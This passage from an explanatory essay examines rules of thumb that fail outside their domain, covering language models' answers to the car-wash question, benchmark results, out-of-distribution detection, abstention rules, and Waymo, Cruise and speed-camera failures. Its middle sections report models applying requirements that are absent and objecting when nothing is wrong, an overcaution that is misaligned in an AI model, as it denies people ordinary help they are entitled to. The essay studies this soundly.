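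Opper also had a survey firm ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5 percent said "drive". Some of the others may have tapped a button without thinking, but the result refutes the common claim that no human would get this wrong.

### What happens when the distance changes

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model overlooked the need for the car or gave it too little weight. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with seven models whose internal probabilities anyone can read. It used three scenarios, each phrased six ways: washing the car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away, and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. Six of the models preferred the right answer on only 9 of their combined 108 prompts. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, did so on 16 of 18.

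Li and colleagues first replaced either the distance or the goal with a blank, a vaguer phrase or one with the opposite implication. Changing the distance in the car-wash question moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal mostly had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. This suggests that distance mattered more, but they don't rely on the size of the difference, because there is no common scale for comparing a change from 100 metres to 100 kilometres with a change from a car wash to a coffee.

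Varying only the distance, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, gave a clearer picture. At each of 14 distances the researchers calculated a score:

score = log(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving, with each extra point multiplying the odds of walking by about 2.7. The same was done for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

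If the need for the car worked like a switch, the car-wash score would be below zero at every distance. If it were just one more consideration, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower:

car-wash score ≈ coffee score + shift

where the shift is a negative number. All seven models fitted the second description better.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
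|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The last column is absurd as advice, since walking to a car wash without the car is pointless at any distance. It makes sense if it reflects the sum of two influences, one that favours walking but weakens with distance and another that favours driving and stays roughly the same.

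GPT-OSS-120B got the right answer because its initial preference for walking was much weaker than Qwen3-32B's, even though it responded less to the need for the car. At 10 metres, mentioning the car wash cut GPT-OSS-120B's odds of choosing walking by a factor of about 20, compared with about 33 for Qwen3-32B, which got every prompt wrong.

In Meehl's example, once we know that a professor has broken his leg, how much he likes films hardly matters for predicting whether he will go to the cinema. The broken leg acts as a switch, a fact that makes the other considerations almost irrelevant. In these models, however, the need for the car only counted against walking, and a short enough distance could outweigh it.

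The shift is less constant than the formula implies. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 points at 10 metres but averaged 4.9. Any two curves that fall with distance will correlate to some extent, so the correlations of 0.80 or higher are weaker evidence than they look. The fact that no model's car-wash curve was flat is stronger evidence.

The method also differs from an ordinary conversation because the researchers read the model's probabilities before it wrote anything. GPT-OSS-20B gave walking to the coffee shop the higher probability even at 100 kilometres, but it might not have recommended walking after writing out its reasons. GPT-OSS-120B, which succeeded under this method, was right in only one of ten runs of Opper's test.

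### The opposite mistake

A model that says "drive" may have taken the car into account, or it may say "drive" whenever a question mentions a car. To separate these, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed by a few words at most. In one version an unstated requirement applied, and in the other it didn't. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, turns something too heavy to carry into something anyone can carry. Human raters agreed on the right answer to each version. The researchers tested ten models in July 2026 and calculated each one's *selectivity*:

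selectivity = P(heeds the requirement when it applies) − P(heeds it when it doesn't)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always gives the cautious answer scores 0, even though it correctly answers every question where the requirement applies.

| | Heeds the requirement when it applies | Heeds it when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
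| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied requirements that were absent more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, so a test without the second versions would have ranked it first, but it came fourth on selectivity. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

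The models still had the most trouble spotting requirements like the car wash's, where an object has to be at the destination. They took account of 73 percent of these and at least 92 percent of every other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, they answered "drive" only 46 percent of the time on average.

Fixes can also fail outside the setting where they worked. On an earlier set of 500 questions, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions it got right every time by 9 percentage points. On the matched pairs, the same instruction lowered the model's selectivity by 0.04, because the model applied more requirements that weren't there. Only one of twelve planned comparisons between a prompt and no prompt showed a reliable improvement, of 0.04.

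The researchers also found the mistake in an automated grader. They gave GPT-5.4 the models' answers to mark, along with a description of the requirement each pair was about. When the requirement didn't apply, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. It made no mistakes when it had only the question and the correct answer to go by.

### Brainteasers and impossible tasks

*BrainBench* (Tang 2026) contains 100 questions like the car wash one, in 20 categories, such as whether to google the troubleshooting steps when your internet connection is down. In March 2026, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3 percent correctly, and GPT-4o answered 39.7 percent correctly. Questions about hidden physical requirements were among the hardest, with an average score of 40 percent. The models did only slightly worse in Chinese (64.0 percent, against 66.6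 percent in English), so the English wording was not the main cause of their errors. Tang says that humans find the questions trivially easy but has no formal human baseline, and Opper's survey suggests that one is needed.

In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues tested a related failure, which they call *salience bias*, in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Their 1,145 questions are requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and include numbers that invite a calculation. A correct answer points out the problem instead of supplying a plan. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, did this 54.8 percent of the time, and eight did so less than 30 percent of the time. Models did worse on questions with more numbers.

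These figures don't estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed. The ranking also depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model in the matched pairs, came tenth out of twelve here.

Models sometimes pointed out the problem but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0 percent of the questions, and it pointed out the problem and declined on 27.1 percent. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task, more than 90 percent of the answers were correct. They conclude that models generally have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. That is likely for these cases, because the models had already mentioned the problem. It is less certain for cases where they never mentioned it, which the test did not include.

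The researchers report that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible improved results substantially. But all of their questions contain an impossible task, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The matched pairs show that an instruction can make a model more cautious without making it better at telling when caution is needed.

### A template that worked alone

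In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), independent researcher Heejin Jo tested which part of a prompt makes a model answer the car-wash question correctly. Jo ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions in February 2026. With no other instructions, the model was wrong every time. With a template that had it set out the situation, task, action and result before recommending anything, it was right 17 times. With extra facts instead of the template, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it was right only six times.

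The step in which the model described the task seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had described the task in terms of the person. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece affects what follows, so "drive" became the natural continuation once the model had written the sentence about the car.

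In March, Jo tested the template on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the template alone produced 100 correct answers out of 100. Jo then put it inside the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

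Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one response, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", filled in the template, and then explained that the car had to be driven there. This explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, including length and the role it gave the model, and Jo did not try removing the suspect lines or moving the template. Both studies used a single question and models from a single company. Neither included a version in which walking was right, so the template might simply have made "drive" more likely.

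Even so, a drop from 100 percent to 30 percent or less is large. Each line of the long prompt served a purpose unrelated to car washes. Programmers don't expect a line about writing style in an ordinary program to affect when a valve opens.

### Are there rules of thumb inside the model?

So far, "rule of thumb" has described what these models do. Researchers have also studied whether it describes how they do it, and their clearest answer is for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked inside several language models as they solved short sums. They found that a small share of the models' *neurons*, the simple units that make up such a network, did most of the computation, and that many of these neurons responded to a crude pattern in the numbers. They did not find the step-by-step method that children learn.

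In a simplified version of the researchers' account, one group of neurons responds to the problem 226 − 68 by making every answer between 150 and 160 more likely, and another does the same for every answer ending in 8. Neither group can subtract, but 158 is the only answer that both make more likely. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose pattern matched a particular kind of problem, the models got that kind wrong more often than other kinds. The patterns therefore probably produce the answers rather than just accompany them.

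Training does not always leave a network relying on rules of thumb. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale with 113 positions. The network used a trigonometric method that works for any pair of numbers on the scale. Early in training it had mostly memorised its examples, and it came to rely on the general method later.

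Nobody has done the same for the car-wash question. A preference for walking plus a roughly fixed shift resembles the arithmetic case, where separate influences add up. But other mechanisms could produce the same curves, and Li and colleagues explicitly limit their claims to behaviour. Behaviour alone is enough to satisfy Wimsatt's broad sense of "heuristic". The mechanism matters more for repairing the model, because if an answer comes from many small influences, there may be no single rule to find and correct.

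### Larger models and longer reasoning

These mistakes may be temporary, and there is a good deal of evidence that better models will stop making them. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than the older GPT-4o on BrainBench. In the July 2026 matched pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took account of every requirement of the car-wash type, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters.

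Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes another test, SimpleBench, as 213 multiple-choice questions meant to be easy for people and hard for models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the SimpleBench leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4 percent, and by June 2026 Claude Fable led with 81.9 percent. The human baseline is 83.7 percent, but it comes from nine people, so the remaining gap means very little. Developers have released stronger models since June, which may score higher.

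The evidence for longer reasoning is weaker. On BrainBench, extended thinking added about three points overall but lowered scores in some categories. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on simple physics, a category with only five questions. Although Tang mentions ten runs per question, the stated total of 300 responses per model implies three, so the drop amounts to four answers out of fifteen.

Among the open models that Li and colleagues tested, size alone didn't solve the problem. Qwen3-14B favoured walking to the car wash much more strongly than the smaller Qwen3-8B. Newer models apply requirements that aren't there more often than they make the original mistake. Someone who asked only the original question would conclude that these models had been fixed.

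The original question is also becoming less informative, because a model can now get it right just because so many people have written about it. On a later page, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, six models unanimously recommend driving. One of them, Sonar Pro, first said "walk" and changed its answer after seeing the others' arguments. Sonar Pro's explanation mentions web pages that describe the question as an "AI test".

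The objection is probably right about the car wash, and may soon be right about most similar questions that people have thought to ask. The objection is harder to assess for questions nobody has thought of. The July results show that a model can stop making a well-known mistake and still make the opposite one, which hardly anyone had been measuring.

### How learned rules differ from coded ones

A coded rule usually leaves a record, such as the relay setting at Sammis–Star or the list of projectiles used to check Crater. No one chose the learned rule "if it's close, walk", so there is no author to ask about its purpose.

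A learned rule has no stated domain either. The training data doesn't supply one, because a list of the data doesn't show which examples produced the rule or which of their features it depends on. Mount Sinai's X-rays were ordinary lung X-rays, and a doctor couldn't have told from them that the network was using the hospital as a cue.

The remaining method is experiment, such as the one in which Li and colleagues varied the distance. An experiment can test only a cue that somebody suspects, and its result may hold only for the wording used. The result also applies only to the version of the model tested, because retraining can change any of the model's rules, including ones that nobody knew it had. By contrast, a programmer can correct the threshold in the watering rule without changing the rest of the program.

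One large advantage of learned rules is that programmers don't have to think of every exception themselves, as they do when they write rules by hand (the qualification problem). No programmer told these models that a sofa is too heavy to carry or that a closed shop can't sell anything. Yet on the earlier set of 500 questions, 14 models accounted for such unstated requirements 84 percent of the time on average. The models have learned far more exceptions than anyone could write down, but there is no list of the ones they missed.

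## Designing for the edge of the domain: limits, checks, abstention and fallback

Developers can't list every exception to a rule, whether they write the rule or let a system learn it, but they can limit the harm from the exceptions they miss. They can write down the intended domain, have the system test each case against it (a *domain check*), let the system decline doubtful cases (*abstention*), and decide beforehand what the system does when it declines a case or a case falls outside the domain (the *fallback*). All four measures depend on simple rules, which can also fail.

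### Writing the domain down

The makers of self-driving cars have gone furthest in defining where a system is meant to work. They call the conditions a system is designed for its *operational design domain*, or ODD. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a vocabulary for describing an ODD. It covers scenery, such as junctions and temporary road structures; environmental conditions, such as rainfall and lighting; and moving things, such as other traffic.

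ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the conditions a car will meet where its operator uses it, and the *current operational domain*, the conditions around it at the moment. In the greenhouse, the ODD was tomatoes in loam. When the grower planted cacti, the target domain expanded to include them, but the ODD stayed the same. ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain, so it asks for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the car crosses it. But the standard doesn't cover requirements for monitoring those conditions, so a car can have a well-written ODD and no reliable way to detect that it has left it.

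ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with the situation, which is close to the failure described in the first section. It calls on developers to deal with the hazardous situations they know about and to search for others. UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to UL, the company behind the standard, developers may use whatever sensors they like but must argue credibly that the car will detect and classify relevant objects within its ODD. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that highly automated cars need this kind of standard as well as ISO 21448.

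Under UL 4600, if a driverless car needs orderly surroundings, its makers must specifically disclaim disorderly ones in the safety case. The standard's scope, which GlobalSpec reproduces in part, includes a fire scene with a crowd in the road, hoses, dead traffic lights and injured people trying to hail driverless cars. Makers whose car can't handle such a scene can't wait until after a failure to say it was never meant to.

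The same discipline works for much simpler rules. Here is the watering rule with its domain written out, using invented figures.

| Entry | What the grower writes |
|---|---|
| Rule | If the probe reads below 20 percent in the morning, open the valve for ten minutes |
| Range | Readings from 10 to 45 percent |
| Cue assumption | A low reading means the roots are short of water, which holds for tomatoes in loam |
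| Base rate | In summer, a bed needs water about one morning in three |
| Error costs | Needless watering wastes a little water, and a missed watering costs a day's growth |
| Simultaneous uses | The pipe can supply four valves at once |

Anyone who reads this before planting cacti will see a problem in the cue assumption or the error costs, since needless watering kills a cactus. The last entry covers a different problem, which is that in a heatwave twelve dry beds may trigger watering at once and none will get enough. ISO's vocabulary has no heading for error costs or for the number of cars making the same decision at once, although the number of cars mattered a great deal in the San Francisco blackout.

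### A boundary that Waymo's cars missed

A written limit on where a system may operate doesn't protect people if the system can't detect that limit. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled the software in 3,871 cars. This chronology comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator.

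The recall report doesn't mention an operational design domain, but a robotaxi plainly shouldn't drive at speed through a lane closed for construction. ISO's vocabulary has a heading for temporary structures, the Phoenix closures were planned in advance, and there were signs and cones on the road, so nobody had to discover this boundary the way the grower discovered that cacti rot. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to the account of a Bay Area couple who said a Waymo had sped through a construction zone.

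Waymo attributes the May events to the software failing to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These causes need different repairs, because better detection would help if the software missed the zone, but not if it detected the cones and another rule outranked them.

A recall from the month before shows the second problem more clearly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, and slowed down without stopping. *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that this recall came after an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio.

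Waymo's repair for construction zones addressed both causes. The new software recognises the zones better, ranks them above other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff help more. Information about planned closures reduces the need for a car to spot a sign at freeway speed, but it doesn't cover a lane the police have just closed. The company resumed freeway service on 25 June.

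### Checking coded rules

The simplest check for a coded rule compares each input with the range in the rule's written domain. It takes a line or two of code, and it would have flagged the size of the foam that struck Columbia and the Patriot battery's hundred hours of operation.

A *consistency check* compares inputs with each other or with what usually happens. Suppose the cactus grit reads 12 percent. That passes the range check, but the bed will read dry every morning, although the written base rate is one morning in three. If mornings were independent, the chance of ten dry readings in a row would be about 1 in 59,000 (3 to the power of 10). In loam such a run would be even rarer, because watering the bed should raise the next reading. Somebody should look at the bed, but the check can't identify the cause, which might be a blocked pipe.

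These checks cover only the signs someone thought to include. The Tornado's height and descent were normal for both an aircraft and a missile, so no range check would have told them apart. A check against the published return routes to Ali Al Salem might have, if the battery had been able to receive those routes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Range checks are almost useless for a learned rule that works on photographs. A picture of an unfamiliar object, such as a cactus, has ordinary pixel values, and only their arrangement is new. Researchers therefore score how unfamiliar the whole input is, which they call *out-of-distribution detection*. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel (2017) proposed a simple baseline that treats a low probability for the system's top answer as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Other methods measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal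 representation. The developer then picks a threshold, often the one that accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs.

Jingyang Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared many such methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*. In their largest test, on a network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline missed about half of the images that differed greatly from the training images and about two thirds of those showing new objects that resembled familiar ones. One of the better methods missed only about a fifth of the very different images, but still missed more than 60 percent of the similar ones. This weakness matters because Lenat's curve suggests that the dangerous cases lie close to the domain.

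Later work by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), gives reasons to expect the difficulty to last. They point out that a network trained to separate cats from dogs has learned only what distinguishes the two, so it can confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane happens to have a feature the network uses to recognise cats. They argue that larger models and more data don't remove this problem. Conversely, a dog that looks like a cat produces an uncertain answer although it is well inside the domain, so uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether an input is outside the domain.

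The detectors also have intended domains. Max Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods on medical images in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) and found that results from everyday photographs didn't carry over. A hospital that chose its detector from a ranking based on everyday photographs could easily pick one that works poorly on medical images.

Detection is even less reliable when unfamiliar inputs are rare, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 100 of a system's 100,000 photographs are unfamiliar, and its detector catches 40 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It will raise 5,035 flags, fewer than 1 percent of them correct, and miss 60 unfamiliar photographs. Whether the detector is worth having depends on what happens after a flag. It may be practical to run a second automatic test on 5,035 photographs, but not to phone a doctor about each one.

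### Chow's rule for abstaining

A system that can pass a case to a person needs a rule for when to do so. C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters, gave the standard answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let a right answer cost nothing, an error cost 1, and a referral cost *d*. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest answer. If the system gives that answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is also 1 − *p*. If it refers the case, the cost is *d*. Referring is cheaper when

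*d* < 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *d*

Suppose a camera in the greenhouse sorts spotted leaves into blight, mildew and harmless spots. A wrong answer costs the grower £20 on average, and checking a leaf herself costs £3 of her time, so *d* is 3/20, or 0.15. The system should answer when its highest probability is at least 0.85. If it gives a leaf a 92 percent chance of blight, answering has an expected cost of £1.60, which is less than the £3 for a check, so it should answer. If it gives another leaf a 70 percent chance of blight, 20 percent of mildew and 10 percent of harmless spots, answering has an expected cost of £6, so it should refer the leaf to her.

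In a batch of 1,000 leaves, the highest probability is 95 percent for 800 leaves and 60 percent for the other 200. A system that always answers makes 40 errors on the easy leaves and 80 on the hard ones, for a total of 120. With Chow's rule, it makes the same 40 errors but refers the 200 hard leaves. Each referral counts as 0.15 of an error, so the referrals add 30 and the total falls to 70.

The referral penalty, *d*, has to include the grower's own mistakes and the waiting time. If she misjudges one hard leaf in ten, *d* rises to 0.25, the threshold falls to 0.75, and the total is 90 instead of 70. A queue like the one in San Francisco can make referral worse than most errors.

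### Why the rule weakens outside the domain

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct. If drifting weedkiller causes spots on some leaves and the system has no category for that, it divides all the probability among blight, mildew and harmless spots. If it assigns 95 percent to blight, Chow's rule puts the expected loss from answering at 0.05. The actual loss is 1, because the answer is certainly wrong.

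One might hope that strange inputs would at least produce hesitant answers. Often they do, but the usual way of calculating the probabilities can push the other way. In a system with two answers, the network adds up the evidence into a score *s* and converts it:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose the score rises in proportion to how yellow a leaf is, because yellow leaves in the training photographs usually had blight. A typical blighted leaf scores 2, which gives a confidence of 88 percent. A leaf twice as yellow scores 4, or 98 percent, and one four times as yellow scores 8, or 99.97 percent. No leaf in the training data was that yellow, so the system gives its highest confidence to a leaf unlike any it was trained on. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence of a common type of network approaches certainty as inputs move far enough from the training data in almost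 any direction.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues gradually distorted images and other inputs, and found that the models' probabilities became less reliable as the distortion grew, for every method they compared. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped most but did not solve the problem. A developer can measure how often a system is right when it reports 95 percent confidence, and correct the figure, but only with labelled cases like those the system will encounter in use.

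Test scoring also discourages language models from abstaining. Adam Kalai and colleagues observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. At a threshold of 75 percent, an error loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Answering only above the threshold is Chow's rule with *t* in place of 1 − *d*.

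*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 language models on questions they should decline, such as ones with missing information or false premises. Extra training in reasoning made the models an average of 24 percent worse at declining. A carefully written instruction helped, but an instruction can also make a model object when nothing is wrong, as the matched pairs in the previous section showed.

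### The Cruise crash

A system that abstains still has to do something. The controller can keep the valve shut until the grower arrives, which is sensible in April but may kill seedlings in a July heatwave. For self-driving cars, engineers call the fallback a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop in a suitable place. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term is too strong, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky action.

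At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a road in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The taxi was following a coded rule for what to do after a collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that in many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had made contact, and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, but it is a reasonable default because a car stopped in traffic can cause a second crash or block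 an ambulance.

The engineering firm Exponent worked out why the software chose the wrong response, and Cruise (2024) included the analysis in a filing with a state regulator. To determine which part of the car had made contact, the software used the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the laser sensors detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact.

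The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere further to pull over. However, its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software looked for a place to stop further on. That was an ordinary data error. The software's mistake about where the impact occurred is closer to a case of a cue no longer indicating what it usually does. Exponent found no evidence of broken sensors or software faults. The laser sensors located the woman's leg correctly, but its position no longer showed where the rest of her body was.

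A much cruder check, which only tested whether the four wheels were turning at the same rate, ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body was obstructing the left rear wheel, so it turned at a different rate from the other three. After a few seconds, the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them. The wheel check did not need to recognise people.

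Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. Suppose a short wait does 1 unit of harm by blocking the lane, while moving a car with someone beneath it does 10,000. By the threshold formula given earlier, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 1 in 10,000. The software already treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it had enough information to apply this rule. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have been aware of the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

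Earlier robotaxis had angered the public by blocking streets, and Koopman speculates that this pressure encouraged Cruise to make its cars move off quickly. Staying put isn't safe everywhere either. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A fallback therefore needs a written statement of where it applies, just as the main rule does. It probably needs more testing than the main rule, because the system uses it when its information is at its worst.

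### Choosing a remedy

After a failure like this, developers can add an exception to the rule, narrow the domain, replace the rule with a richer model, or leave the decision to people.

Adding an exception is quick, and the result is easy to read. Cruise did roughly this when it updated its collision software so that the car would have stayed still on 2 October. This approach makes most sense when the failures are few, well understood and easy to detect. But exceptions accumulate, and each one needs a correct condition for when it stops applying and a priority relative to the others. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

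Narrowing the domain makes a system less useful, but it also makes it safer even before anyone understands the fault, so it is the natural first step while an investigation continues. Waymo restricted freeway driving before it knew why its cars were entering construction zones. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, it also tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy for the flooded roads. The new boundary should be easier to detect than the old one. A car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway, but it has to recognise a closed lane from signs and cones. A ban on all freeways is therefore much more likely to work than a ban on closed lanes, although it is far cruder.

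A richer model can learn exceptions that nobody would have written down, as the language models did with sofas and closed shops. It suits tasks where exceptions are common and varied and there are plenty of examples to learn from. With few examples, Gigerenzer and Brighton's results favour the simple rule. People also can't read a richer model's boundary, so they have to test the model instead of inspecting it.

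People are the best fallback when exceptions are frequent or very harmful, there is time to think, and those deciding get clear feedback. Koopman believes a safety driver in the Cruise car could have prevented the dragging, and that the company removed these drivers too early. That may be true of this crash, but a person who only supervises a reliable system tends to stop checking it, so having a person make the decision works better than having them watch the machine make it.

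These remedies work well in sequence. A company can narrow the domain immediately, leave the excluded cases to people, and widen the domain again as it collects examples and adds exceptions or trains a better model. The usual obstacle is commercial, because a narrow domain costs money every week and the failures it prevents never appear in the accounts.

### The cost of checking too much

Too many checks can make a system useless. If a developer adds 20 checks that each wrongly stop 1 percent of ordinary cases, and the checks err independently, 18 percent of ordinary cases will fail at least one (1 − 0.99^20). With 50 checks, 39 percent will. People then ignore the warnings or find a way to switch them off. The system can end up less safe than one with no checks, because its owners think they are protected.

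The objection is a good argument against adding checks without counting their false alarms, but a weaker one against checks with mild consequences. As with the siren and the gun, the right threshold depends on what a flag sets off. Waymo's new software slows the car when it *may* be in a construction zone, and many more false alarms are acceptable when the car only slows than when it comes to a full stop. The greenhouse controller can respond to ten dry mornings by adding a line to the grower's weekly list, and keep its loud alarm for a burst pipe.

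Mild responses have drawbacks too. Slowing on a freeway for no reason creates some risk of a rear-end collision, which also worried Ford. Developers can settle such trade-offs only by counting how often each check fires in ordinary use and how often it is right. A check that has fired 5,000 times and been right twice needs a less disruptive response or a better cue, unless those two cases were serious enough to justify the 4,998 false alarms.

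## Auditing a system for rules used outside their domain

Checks built into a system catch only the problems its developers thought of, so the system also needs an *audit*, an examination ideally done by people who did not build it. To find rules used outside their domain, an auditor works out the conditions under which each rule is right and compares them with the cases the system now receives. Nobody made that comparison for a set of English speed cameras, and their mistakes went unnoticed for about four years.

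### A speed limit that changed too quickly

On some English motorways, electronic signs lower the speed limit when traffic builds up and raise it again afterwards. HADECS3X cameras photograph drivers who exceed the limit. National Highways, the government company that runs the motorways, began upgrading these cameras in 2019. The terms of reference for a later inquiry, *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), report about 2,650 wrong activations at 154 cameras since 2021, fewer than 0.1 percent of the total. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, the roads minister, Lightwood, told Parliament in December 2025 that the total was about 6 million, so roughly one activation in 2,300 was wrong.

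Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, led the inquiry, and the government published her review in November 2026. According to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026), she attributes the errors to rapid changes in the displayed limit, which the cameras did not register. Auto Express's *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between the signs and the cameras, presumably to give drivers time to slow down. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* explains that if a limit changed and changed back within that time, the camera kept using an outdated value.

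In a simplified version with invented times, a sign drops from 60 mph to 40, then returns to 60 ten seconds later. The camera misses the change back, begins to enforce 40 when its delay runs out, and photographs a driver who is doing a legal 57. The camera used its stored limit as a cue for the limit on the sign, which relied on the unstated condition that the sign would stay the same for longer than the delay.

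Auto Express calls this a plain software fault, which is a fair description. These signs exist to change the limit, so quick changes were arguably part of the cameras' ordinary work, and a rule that couldn't handle them was bad inside its own domain. But the fault would have been just as hard to find whether it was called a software fault or a rule used outside its domain, because the cameras were right whenever the limit held steady.

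A driver discovered the problem by accident, when dashcam footage showed a different speed limit from the one the camera had enforced. On 25 January 2025, Avon and Somerset police told National Highways about a possible problem on the M5. Westall writes that the errors could have stayed undetected without the footage.

### What a low error rate can prove

An auditor who checked 300 of the cameras' activations at random would have had an 88 percent chance of finding no errors. If she found none, she could have correctly reported that the error rate was probably below 1 percent.

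That figure comes from a standard calculation. If a rule fails with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

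*p* ≈ 3/*n*

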